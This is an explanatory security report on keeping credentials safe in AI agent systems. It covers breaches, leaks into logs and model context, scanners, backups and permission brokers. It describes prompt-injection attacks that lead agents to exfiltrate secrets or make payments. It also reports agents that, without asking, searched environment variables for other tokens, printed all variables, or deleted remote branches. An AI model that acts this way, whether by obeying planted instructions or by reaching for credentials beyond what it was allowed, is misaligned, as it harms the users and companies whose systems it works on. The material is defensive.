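CircleCI learned of the problem only when a customer reported suspicious GitHub activity on 29 December. On 4 January, 13 days after the theft, it told all customers to replace their secrets. By the time it published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorized access to other systems, though CircleCI acknowledged that it could not detect such access itself.

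CircleCI needed a week to replace its customers' GitHub OAuth tokens, even after GitHub raised its limits on requests. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives a repair time of 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about 28 days, for replacing the secrets of teams that used CircleCI to deploy applications to the ministry's cloud platform. A secret that the attacker copied on 22 December and the ministry replaced on the last day, 1 February, would have been usable for 41 days.

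CircleCI now recommends that customers avoid storing long-lived credentials with it where they can. Much like the agents in Hartman's draft, a deployment job can instead prove its identity with a short-lived token and receive temporary access, so the company has far fewer stored secrets to encrypt.

### LastPass: backups to attack offline

LastPass is a password manager that keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022, it stored encrypted backups of these vaults in Amazon's cloud. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes in detail how an attacker obtained the backups.

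In August 2022, the attacker compromised a LastPass developer's laptop and copied 14 source code repositories. These contained the backup key only in encrypted form, and the key to decrypt it was in the work vaults of four senior employees. LastPass therefore believed that the backup key was still safe and focused on replacing credentials stored in the repositories in plaintext. It also replaced its Amazon access keys.

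Meanwhile, the attacker had broken into the home computer of one of those employees through an outdated media server. The attacker used malware to record the employee's master password and a stolen cookie to bypass the second login check. On 20 August, nine days after the first security alert, the attacker exported the employee's vault, which contained the missing decryption key and an Amazon access key. The attacker continued copying the backups until 22 September.

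LastPass followed the usual advice and kept the encrypted key and the key that decrypted it in different places, but the same attacker eventually reached both. Toubba (2023), LastPass's chief executive, reports in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that a database used for multi-factor login was also encrypted, and that its separately stored key was stolen in the same breach.

The customers' vaults had another layer of encryption. The key to each vault came from the customer's master password, which LastPass never received, so the vault contents remained encrypted after the attacker opened the backups, except for details such as website addresses. If LastPass had held the keys, the attacker might have obtained every password at once.

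People choose passwords that others can guess. An attacker with a copy of an encrypted vault can guess a password, derive the key from it and try to decrypt the vault, as many times as they like. MIT told its LastPass users that attackers with a copy could now try to guess their master passwords "at their leisure". On a live website, by contrast, the company could block an account after ten wrong guesses.

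The average time to find a randomly chosen password is

*t* = *M* / 2*g*

where *M* is the number of equally likely passwords and *g* is the number of guesses per second. To reduce *g*, LastPass by default ran each password through 100,100 rounds of a deliberately slow calculation. Suppose an attacker can still make a million guesses per second. A password of eight random lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities and would take 29 hours on average. Four words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 would take about 58 years. A vault with a tenth of the rounds would take a tenth of the time.

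Attackers probably did open some of the vaults. In March, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that US federal agents had linked a $150 million cryptocurrency theft to the attack on an online password manager. Independent researchers had found dozens of earlier victims who had all stored the recovery phrases for their cryptocurrency in LastPass. Many had fairly simple master passwords and old accounts, which often had far fewer rounds. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, traced more than $35 million in related thefts, including a wave in September 2025, three years after the breach (*TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*).

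LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity that it knew of no conclusive evidence connecting the thefts to its breach, and the ICO saw no evidence that the attacker had read vault data in unencrypted form. The evidence for a link is circumstantial, based on what the victims had in common and how the money moved. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if so many careful investors had lost their recovery phrases in some other way.

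A company that stores secrets for agents can avoid this kind of guessing by using random data keys instead of deriving them from a password that a person remembers. A random 256-bit key has too many possible values to guess at any speed, so a thief with the backup would have to steal the key or find a weakness in the encryption.

### How long a copy has to stay secure

A company can't take back a copied ciphertext. If *V* is the time for which the stolen secret will remain valid and *D* is the time until the thief can decrypt it, the copy is harmless only if

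*V* < *D*

The thief may shorten *D* by guessing a password, stealing a key or waiting for someone to find a weakness in the encryption. After the theft, the company can control only *V*, which it does by replacing the secret.

Re-encrypting a company's records doesn't protect a copy that has already been stolen. LastPass has since raised its default to 600,000 rounds, but vaults stolen in 2022 still have the old number. Similarly, replacing a wrapping key protects against a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the records. Once the thief has both, only replacing the secrets themselves helps. In August 2022, LastPass could still have made the stolen backup key useless by re-encrypting the backups with a new key before the attacker downloaded them.

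For GitHub, the broker can keep *V* short by storing an App's private key and requesting installation tokens that last an hour. If a thief needs a day to decrypt a stored token, it will have expired by then. The private key stays valid until someone deletes it, so the company should replace it regularly and after every suspected theft, even if the thief got only ciphertext. Cryptocurrency recovery phrases are at the other extreme, because their owners can't change them and have to move the money to a new wallet.

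Companies' usual assumption that encryption will outlast the secret it protects now needs more care. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

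The joint statement names no algorithms, so it is not evidence that AES-GCM or Tokenizer's encryption is weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a new attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds than real systems use, so it affected no production systems.

Tokenizer's key pair uses Curve25519, a form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the current move from elliptic-curve and RSA algorithms to post-quantum ones, so anyone who runs a similar proxy will probably have to replace its encryption eventually. They can re-encrypt the tokens in their database with a new algorithm, but they should also replace any tokens that haven't expired, because a thief may already have copies encrypted with the old algorithm.

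## Keeping secrets out of logs, exports, backups and model context

Encrypting a stored token doesn't protect plaintext copies of it elsewhere. A user may have pasted the token into a chat, or a program may have printed it in an error message. A company can search its records for secrets and mask the ones it finds (redaction), or it can design its records so that secrets never get into them. Redaction is easier to add to an existing system, but it works only on secrets that a program can recognize.

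### One pasted token and its copies

Suppose the coding agent fails to log in to GitHub, so its user pastes a token into the chat and tells it to try again. The application saves the message in the conversation history and sends that history to the model's provider at every later step. The company that runs the application and the model's provider may now both have the token in their records.

When the agent runs a command containing the token, it adds a copy to the conversation history and perhaps another to the command line's history file. If the command fails, the error message may repeat the token, and the application passes that message to the model as tool output. Many companies also record traces, which are step-by-step accounts of a task that engineers use to find faults. A trace that includes the model's input contains every copy in the conversation so far.

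The model can then make more copies of the token. When a conversation gets too long, many agent programs have the model summarize the older part, and a summary that explains how to log in may include the token. The model may also save the token to its memory for later sessions, or write it into a script that it commits to the repository. Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, warns that coding assistants can copy secrets from `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys, into the code they generate.

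Some of these copies become public. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security firm Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and handoff notes that developers had committed to GitHub.

Deleting the chat message leaves the other copies in place, each with its own readers and backups. Revoking the token at GitHub makes every copy useless at once, so the user should do that first.

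A key can also enter the context without anyone mentioning it in a chat. Coding agents read an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, examines keys that leaked through these files. In more than 80% of cases, a person had typed the key in, usually to get a tool working, and forgotten to remove it.

### Debug output becomes model context

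The largest study of such leaks concerns skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. They narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates by searching the text and code, then ran those with Claude Code in isolated containers.

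The researchers gave each skill fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and program arguments. Each credential contained a marker unique to that skill, so they could trace any leak to its source. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained a hostile instruction. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

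The paper reports confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills had 1,371 separate issues, and the paper classes 1,007 of them as information exposure. That is 73.5% of the issues in careless skills and 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills. The 352 skills affected were about 2% of the sample. The paper attributes these exposures to debug logging, although its category also includes responses from outside services.

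Debug logging leaks secrets because an agent program captures whatever a script prints and gives it to the model. A developer might print a token to check that the script has loaded it, which is fairly harmless when it appears only on the developer's own screen. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens. Anyone who can put text in front of that agent can then try asking for the tokens.

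Chen and colleagues probably missed many leaks that happen only occasionally, because on ordinary tasks they counted a leak only if it appeared in at least two of the three runs. A leak that occurs in one run out of ten would meet that condition about 3% of the time. A print statement usually runs every time, so the method was best at finding leaks from print statements, which were the most common kind in the study.

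### Approved commands saved with their passwords

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Some approvals cover a general pattern, but others record the exact command, including any password in it.

Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file in early November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that about 1.1% of the copies contained a real secret. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with two current models and attributed it to Claude Code, not to the model.

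Other firms have counted related leaks. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) covers GitGuardian's count of secrets in the same settings file, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covers Lakera's search of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes Hush Security's examination of the configuration files that specify which MCP servers agents use and how they log in to them. All four firms sell security products, so they benefit from alarming figures.

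| Firm | What it searched | What it found | Did it test the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | 104,185 public copies of the settings file | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | No |
| Apiiro, wider search | Also older versions, shared settings and chat transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | No |
| GitGuardian | Settings files uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 secrets in 23,276 projects | Yes, and 5,343 worked when found |
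| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages | Live credentials in 33 of 428 settings files | Not stated |
| Hush Security | About 82,000 configuration files | A hardcoded credential in 12% of credential slots | No |

GitGuardian's total is much larger than Apiiro's mainly because it includes files that developers have since deleted. GitGuardian's monthly count fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and the company doesn't know why.

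Hush's 12% is a share of slots, the places in a file where a credential belongs, not of files. The other slots include placeholders and empty fields, so the share is presumably higher among configurations that people use. People hardcode keys partly because many services don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took long-lived credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often came from configuration files.

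Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the settings files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the program tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand. In all of the roughly 3,000 cases GitGuardian checked, the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. That is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, though it doesn't show who uploaded them. Apiiro's data suggests that the agent often helped upload them. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with a secret in the current file, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file.

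### What a scanner can recognize

Only a scanner can deal with secrets that have already spread or that users paste into a chat, since no design can remove the former or prevent the latter. The scanner needs to look beyond source code, because one in four of the internal leaks in GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) came from outside it.

Scanning can also catch a secret before it spreads. The tool described in GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security* checks a user's message before the model receives it, and can block the message if it contains a secret. It also checks file reads and commands before they run. Blocking the message with the pasted token would have prevented every copy in the example above. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove recognizable credentials from a script's output before it enters the model's context.

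Secrets can be hard to recognize. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `ghp_` for some GitHub tokens, and a scanner finds those easily. But a database password may be an ordinary word, such as `bluebird` in a command that contains `PGPASSWORD=bluebird`, and nothing about the word itself marks it as a secret.

Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they flagged 907, or 81%, so using both is worthwhile, but neither flagged the other 215. The 81% may also overstate the share of secrets they found, because a flagged file may contain other secrets that they missed. In Hush's data, 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identified the service they belonged to.

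For unknown formats, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A random 40-character key that uses 16 different characters typically scores about 3.7 bits per character. The password `bluebird` scores 2.75 because the letter *b* appears twice. But `branches`, a normal word in a Git command, scores 3. A threshold low enough to catch the password would therefore flag much of the surrounding text too.

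A scanner can use context instead and mask whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`. This works for commands that someone thought to list, but not for a message like "log in with bluebird". A language model might recognize the password in that message, but the company would then be showing it to another model.

A broker can avoid the problem for its own secrets because it has their exact values and can search outgoing text for them, whatever they look like. It can't do this for a token that a user has just pasted, since it has no stored copy to match. Exact matching also fails if the secret changes form, as in Microsoft's test of GitHub's masking.

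Old copies also limit redaction. Hush checked the Git history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found that 243 of them held a secret someone had deleted from the current file. Chen and colleagues found credentials in more than 50 independent copies of repositories whose owners had removed them. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single software image. A scanner alert is therefore useful mainly for showing the company which secret to replace.

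Speed matters because attackers use the same tools. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm and ran TruffleHog on its victims' files. GitGuardian later analyzed 6,943 machines infected by a second version and counted 33,185 different secrets.

### Why ignore files don't hide a secret from the model

Developers often rely on ignore files, which list paths for a program to skip. Git's version, `.gitignore`, keeps files out of a repository but has no effect on what an agent can read. Git's ignore rules can also fail to keep a file out of the repository. Claude Code adds its settings file to the developer's personal ignore list, which stays on one computer, so someone who copies the project to another machine doesn't get that protection. Git also continues to track a file that someone has already committed, even if an ignore rule now covers it.

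*How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, from the code-hosting company GitLab, recommends putting the rule in the project's own `.gitignore`, which is copied along with the code. GitLab can also reject any upload that adds a file with this name. That check doesn't cover changes to a copy already in the repository, so the developer has to remove existing copies first.

Some coding agents have their own ignore files, such as `.cursorignore`, which stop the agent from opening listed files while it explores a project. But *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from the identity software company Auth0, points out that ignore files don't filter what a program loads and puts into the model's prompt.

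The same gap exists when the agent runs a command. Suppose the ignore file lists `.env`, and the coding agent runs the project's tests to check its fix. The ignore rule doesn't apply to the test program, which reads `.env` and tries to connect to the database. If the connection fails, the error message may include the full database address, with the password in it. The agent receives that message as output, even though it never opened the file and the ignore rule worked as intended.

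TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions were to take a GitLab token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

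The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file. It printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

This is a single case, and NordLayer, the company that reported it, sells a product that monitors AI use and can redact prompts, as TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* explains. But the case involved no attacker or unusual request, and an ignore rule for the configuration file wouldn't have prevented the last step. If the file had contained only the GitLab token, the first ten sessions would have exposed one secret instead of several.

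An agent program may also upload files that the model never requested. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, describes a researcher who planted a fake API key and database password in a `.env` file. Both appeared unmasked in the traffic when xAI's Grok Build agent uploaded the entire repository to cloud storage.

### Logs and traces

A company controls the format of its own logs, so it can do better than search them for secrets. The logging code should write only fields from an approved list. After the broker opens a pull request, for instance, it could record this:

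```
time:         2026-12-05T10:42:07Z
tenant:       42
operation:    open_pull_request
credential:   credentials/9107
host:         api.github.com
result:       201
duration:     412 ms
```

The `credential` field identifies a database row, so an investigator can find out which token the broker used without seeing it. If the log includes only fields on an approved list, a new header such as `X-Partner-Key` stays out until someone decides to include it. A log that includes everything except fields with names such as `password` will expose the new header unless someone adds it to the exclusion list.

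Some services, such as FRED, take the key as part of the web address, so a log of full addresses would contain the key. The broker should record the host and the name of the operation, and drop everything after the question mark.

Error messages are harder to keep free of secrets because other people's programs write them. The broker can log a numeric error code and keep the full text separately for a few days, limiting access to a few readers and scanning the text for secrets before they see it. Redaction is useful here because nobody can predict what the text will contain.

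Traces should leave out request headers and bodies by default. With a credential-injecting proxy, a trace recorded inside the sandbox shows at most the placeholder, but one recorded on the proxy's outgoing side shows the real token. An engineer who turns on detailed tracing at the proxy to fix a fault could leave the real token readable for as long as the trace exists.

Crash reports can also leak secrets. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* cites the security vendor's earlier finding that secrets in environment variables often leaked through logs, memory dumps and stored software images. A memory dump of the broker contains any token it was using when it crashed, so the company should disable these dumps or protect them like the tokens.

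### What the model needs to see

Tool definitions deserve the same scrutiny as logs because the application sends them to the model with every request. Auth0 describes a notification tool whose definition required a server key. To make it work, the developer put the real key in the model's instructions, where any user could try asking for it. Adding "never reveal this key" to those instructions is unreliable because a prompt injection may get around it.

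Auth0's solution removes the key from the definition. The model supplies the device and the message, and the program that carries out the request then fetches the key. Auth0 adds that the key can safely be on the same machine, even in an environment variable. That is reasonable for an assistant whose only tool sends notifications, but not for a coding agent, which can print environment variables.

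Apiiro recommends referring to secrets by variable name in approved commands and approving patterns instead of exact commands. The settings file would then contain `$GITLAB_TOKEN` instead of the token itself, but this protects only the file.

### Exports and settings pages

An export of a tenant's settings should contain a reference such as `credentials/9107` in place of each token. Whoever imports the file has to connect the account again. This is a nuisance when a company moves many projects at once, but people email exports and attach them to support requests, and a token in one could work for years. The importing system must also check that each reference belongs to the tenant, or the export would allow the swap attack.

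Settings pages should treat secrets as write-only. A user can enter a new token or delete the old one, but the application never sends the stored value back to the browser. It shows only that a token exists and when someone last changed it. A common mistake is to fill the field with dots and then save the dots as the new token when the user changes another setting. The application should keep the stored token if the user doesn't edit the field.

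Published packages and software images are exports too. About one in 13 of the settings files that Lakera found on npm contained credentials, and GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub. A developer can avoid this by listing the files to include in a package, instead of the files to leave out. Endor Labs notes that data notebooks save output along with the code, so the author should clear that output before sharing a notebook.

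### Entering a secret outside the chat

Users paste tokens into chats partly because the application gives them nowhere else to put them. *Elicitation* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, forbids servers from requesting passwords, API keys or access tokens through ordinary forms in the agent's program. MCP instead provides URL mode, in which the user enters the secret on a separate web page.

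With the coding agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the tool that opens a pull request.
2. The MCP server finds that it has no GitHub token for this user. It replies with a web address and a short explanation.
3. The agent's program shows the user the address and asks for permission to open it.
4. The user enters the token on that page, in a browser. The page could also send the user to GitHub to grant access, so that nobody has to handle a token.
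5. The server stores the token under the user's identity.
6. The agent's program repeats the original call, and the server uses the stored token.

The agent's program receives only confirmation that the user agreed to open the page. The token never passes through the chat, the model's context or the program's logs, and the server must not send it back later.

This works only if the agent can't see the page. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version that introduced URL mode, requires the program to open the page so that neither the program nor the model can read what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, the program may use Apple's protected browser window but not the kind that an app can inspect. An agent that controls the user's whole browser through some other tool could presumably still read the page.

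The server must also check that the person signed in on the linked page is the one who started the request. Otherwise, Mallory could start a request and send the link to Bob, who uses the same server. If Bob then granted access to his GitHub account, the server could attach that access to Mallory's account.

Older programs may not support URL mode. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to text editors, has the same rule and forbids agents from falling back to a form when URL mode is unavailable. The agent must find another safe method or let the operation fail. These rules apply only to software that follows the specification, and a user can paste a token into the chat out of habit, so a scanner at the chat box is still worth having.

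### Backups without their keys

A backup of the application's database will include its encrypted tokens, so the main precaution is to keep the decryption key out of the backup. GitLab's backup command, for example, saves the database but leaves out the configuration files, one of which contains the database encryption key. GitLab recommends backing up the configuration separately, because storing encrypted data in the same place as its key defeats the purpose of encrypting it. Keeping them apart makes a thief or a careless employee less likely to expose both.

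The separation creates a new way to lose data. Without the key file, GitLab can't decrypt several kinds of stored information, including the variables that hold secrets for automatic jobs. Many customers forget to save the file, so a change to GitLab's code adds a warning after each backup. A company needs to back up both the data and the key file, under different accounts, and practice restoring them together. LastPass's breach showed that an attacker with enough time may still reach both.

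Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted tokens. Suppose the company backs up its database on Sunday. On Tuesday, tenant 42 disconnects its GitHub account, and the application deletes the stored token. On Wednesday, a disk fails and the company restores Sunday's copy, which puts the token back in the database. If nobody revoked it at GitHub, the agent can use it again without the tenant's knowledge.

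The application should therefore revoke a token at GitHub before it deletes its own copy. It should also keep a list of deleted credentials outside the database, so that restoring a backup doesn't overwrite the list. The list needs only row numbers and deletion times. After a failure, the company can restore the database with the broker switched off and delete every credential the list shows as deleted since Sunday. It can then check with each provider whether the remaining tokens still work, and start the broker.

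The broker's records of the permissions it grants need similar treatment. The broker described by He and Yu accepts each certificate only once, but a database restored from Sunday's backup would not show that an agent used a certificate on Monday, so the broker could accept it again. The simplest solution is to cancel all outstanding permissions after a restore and have the agents apply again.

A company could instead leave tokens out of its backups and ask tenants to reconnect their accounts after a disaster. With several hundred tenants, that might stop some agents for days. A company that uses a GitHub App has an easier choice, because it can create a new private key for the App rather than restore the old one.

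### Planting a fake secret

The surest way to find out where secrets end up is to plant a fake one and search for it. Chen and colleagues did this with their marked credentials, and the researcher who tested Grok Build did it with a single file. A company can run the same test on its own agent:

1. Create a different fake secret for each place where a real one could enter, such as the chat, an environment variable, a configuration file and the broker's store.
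2. Set up a test service that accepts the fakes, so that successful requests work as usual.
3. Have the agent complete normal tasks. Then make some tasks fail, and put hostile instructions in the material for others.
4. Search everything the system produced, including model inputs, conversation histories, summaries, memory, logs, traces, crash reports, generated code and exports. Restore a backup and search that too.

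The fakes should differ in form as well. One could look like a GitHub token and another like an invented word, such as `marlowbasket`. If the logs contain the word but not the token, only a scanner is protecting them, and a real password would get through. A fake that turns up also shows where the leak began, because the company used each one in only one place.

The search needs a positive control, like the one in Corvic's test. The tester can put one fake secret directly into a log and confirm that the search finds it. Otherwise, a search that missed secrets because it skipped compressed files would seem to show that there were none.

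The number of runs matters because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. If a tester sees no leak in *n* independent runs, the true leak rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 63% after three runs and about 3% after 100. The result also applies only to the tasks tested, so the company should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or changes its logging.

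The tester should look for encoded versions of the secret too. Base64, a common way to write data as plain text, converts three bytes at a time into four characters, so the same secret has three possible encodings depending on where it starts. One standard login header encodes the username and password together, so a search for the encoded password might find it for one user and miss it for another whose name is a letter longer.

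## Does hiding a secret help if the agent can still use it?

A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to use real secrets, even if the company has planted fake ones throughout its system, searched everything the system produced and found none outside the broker. The agent can delete a branch, pay a bill or publish a file without seeing a key, so engineers disagree about how much hiding the key achieves.

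People who favor hiding secrets consider theft the greater harm. A thief can use a copied key from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, as METR's attacker did for about three weeks. A broker's rules and quotas don't apply to a thief who calls the service directly.

Others object that a single bad action may do serious harm even if the secret stays hidden. A company that has paid a fraudulent invoice is little better off because the attacker never saw its banking key. Harm can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that were trying to help when they deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, or attempted to change a production database. Agents could have done the same with credentials they couldn't read.

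Hiding secrets would have helped in another of Anthropic's examples. After a login error, an agent began searching environment variables and configuration files, without asking, for other tokens it could use. It would not have found those tokens if they had been outside the sandbox.

### How theft and misuse differ

| | An attacker steals the key | An attacker misuses a hidden key through the agent |
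|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until the key expires or someone revokes it | Until the session ends, unless the attacker creates new access |
| Place | Anywhere the service accepts the key | Only through the broker, within its rules |
| Detection | The leak may go unnoticed, and only the service sees later calls | The broker can record every call, but a harmful one may look normal |
| Reversal | Revoking the key prevents further use but undoes nothing | Ending the session prevents further use but undoes nothing |

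Leaks can be very hard to notice. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put secrets directly into the context of a small open model and asked it to summarize web pages with hostile instructions in their metadata. In 480 runs, the model sent sensitive data to the attacker about 89% of the time. Checks on the model's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the user still received an ordinary summary. Splitting the data across several requests reduced the leakage visible in any single request by 73%.

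With a broker, the agent has no key in its context to send, and investigators can start from a log of the agent's calls. But the log entry for a sabotaged pull request looks the same as the entry for a good one.

A hijacked agent can also use a short session to create access that outlasts it. With enough permission on GitHub, it could add the attacker's key to a repository, and that key would remain after the session ended. METR's attacker similarly installed a login key on the server. Operators should therefore block, or require separate approval for, any operation that creates keys, adds users, authorizes applications or registers webhooks (addresses that a service automatically sends data to).

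A broker doesn't by itself make an action reversible, but the operator can choose operations that are easier to undo. The agent could open a draft pull request instead of merging one, or schedule a payment for the next morning so that someone has time to cancel it.

### Corvic's threat ratings

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault like the one Corvic sells. Each score is the threat's likelihood times its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

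| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a credential by sending it to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

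These scores are judgments by the vendor's own experts, not measurements, so the fall from 20 to 4 for theft doesn't mean that a vault prevents four out of five thefts. The general pattern is still plausible. The scores fall most for threats that involve copying a secret and much less for connectors with too many privileges, because hiding a token doesn't remove its write access.

The drop in Corvic's prompt injection score from 25 to 12 is harder to assess. Of the 43 hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, 19 targeted secrets, so hiding every secret would have defeated at most 44% of them. That share is fairly close to Corvic's reduction of about half, but it doesn't account for how much damage each attack could do. A score of 12 seems too low for an agent that can pay bills.

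### The missing comparison

Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable extension of their work would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses a vault, which would replace their judgment with a measurement. No published study appears to have run such a benchmark both with and without a credential broker, so nobody knows how much hiding the secret reduces successful attacks overall.

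AgentDojo is the obvious benchmark for testing whether hiding secrets helps, but testers would have to add readable keys and attacks that try to steal them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes AgentDojo as giving an agent ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, each paired with an attacker's goal. Attacks are scored on the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment. Hiding a key would probably change these scores very little, because an attacker who wants the agent to send money through its banking tool doesn't need one.

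Testers should vary the key's permissions separately from its visibility, because a broker often changes both. That requires four versions of the same agent: one with a broad key it can read, one with a broad key it can't read, one with a narrow key it can read and one with a narrow key it can't read. For each version, the testers would record whether the attacker got the key, whether the attacker's action succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.

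The closest existing test varies only the permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small open models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, with hostile text in the material they read. Each time a model chose its next action after reading that text, the test submitted the same request with a broad credential and with three kinds of narrow credential, so differences between the results couldn't come from the model choosing differently.

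The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of these with the broad credential and none with any of the narrow ones. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so they aren't evidence that narrow permissions help. The narrow credentials didn't block any legitimate requests, but Hagverdiyev had written the permitted actions for each task in advance. He acknowledges that no out-of-task action should succeed if the rules are correct and enforcement works. One of the narrow credentials was also tied to a private key with DPoP, which made no difference because the attacks in this comparison misused the credential without stealing it.

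Hagverdiyev also ran six AgentDojo tasks with one small model. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad policy and in none of 24 with the narrow one. However, the model encountered the hostile text in only 15 of the broad-policy runs and 17 of the narrow-policy runs, and it completed the user's task in only five and six, respectively. Narrow permissions also don't necessarily stop an agent from repeating an allowed action. In an earlier trial, a model made the same legitimate payment twice, and the service accepted both because the permission didn't limit the number of payments. He and Yu's proposed single-use certificates would have prevented the second payment.

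### How a read-only request becomes a payment

Permissions are harder to keep narrow when several agents share a task. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which nobody steals a credential:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. This agent, the orchestrator, can pass parts of the work to other agents.
2. The orchestrator opens a message that contains hostile text requesting a payment.
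3. It passes the payment request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only.
4. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognizes the credential and sends the money.

The payment service identified its caller correctly. It had no way to find out that the user had asked only for a summary.

The finance agent is also unlikely to object. Anthropic explains that a subordinate agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. Claude Code therefore uses a second model to check a task when one agent delegates it, while the system can still compare the task with what the user wrote. The second model checks again when the results come back, because hostile text may have taken over the subordinate agent in the meantime. The second model can make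 mistakes too, so it shouldn't be the only protection for a payment.

A more reliable method is to attach a grant to each handover and let the recipient narrow it but never widen it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the user permits, *A*₁ the set the orchestrator receives and *A*₂ the set the finance agent receives, the broker enforces

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

For the invoices, the grants and the attempted payment could look like this:

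```
user to orchestrator:           read  inbox/invoices      until 17:00
orchestrator to finance agent:  read  inbox/invoices/318  until 16:10
finance agent requests:         pay   supplier 77         refused
```

The orchestrator never had permission to pay, so it can't give that permission to the finance agent. The hostile message may persuade both agents, but the broker doesn't read it and only compares the requested action with the grant.

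### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker of this kind in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a signed token for the user's grant. To delegate work, an agent exchanges its token for a new one. The broker limits the new token to the smaller task, ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity and sets it to expire soon. As with Fly.io's macaroons, agents can add restrictions but can't remove any. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model, and records the chain of agents behind the call. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

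For comparison, they built a system in which agents pass around one broad token and the model decides what is permitted. They tested both systems against four threats:

- a hijacked agent misuses its legitimate authority;
- a thief reuses a stolen token;
- hostile text leads an agent to exceed the permissions its task needs;
- an attacker takes over a subordinate agent that has received too much authority.

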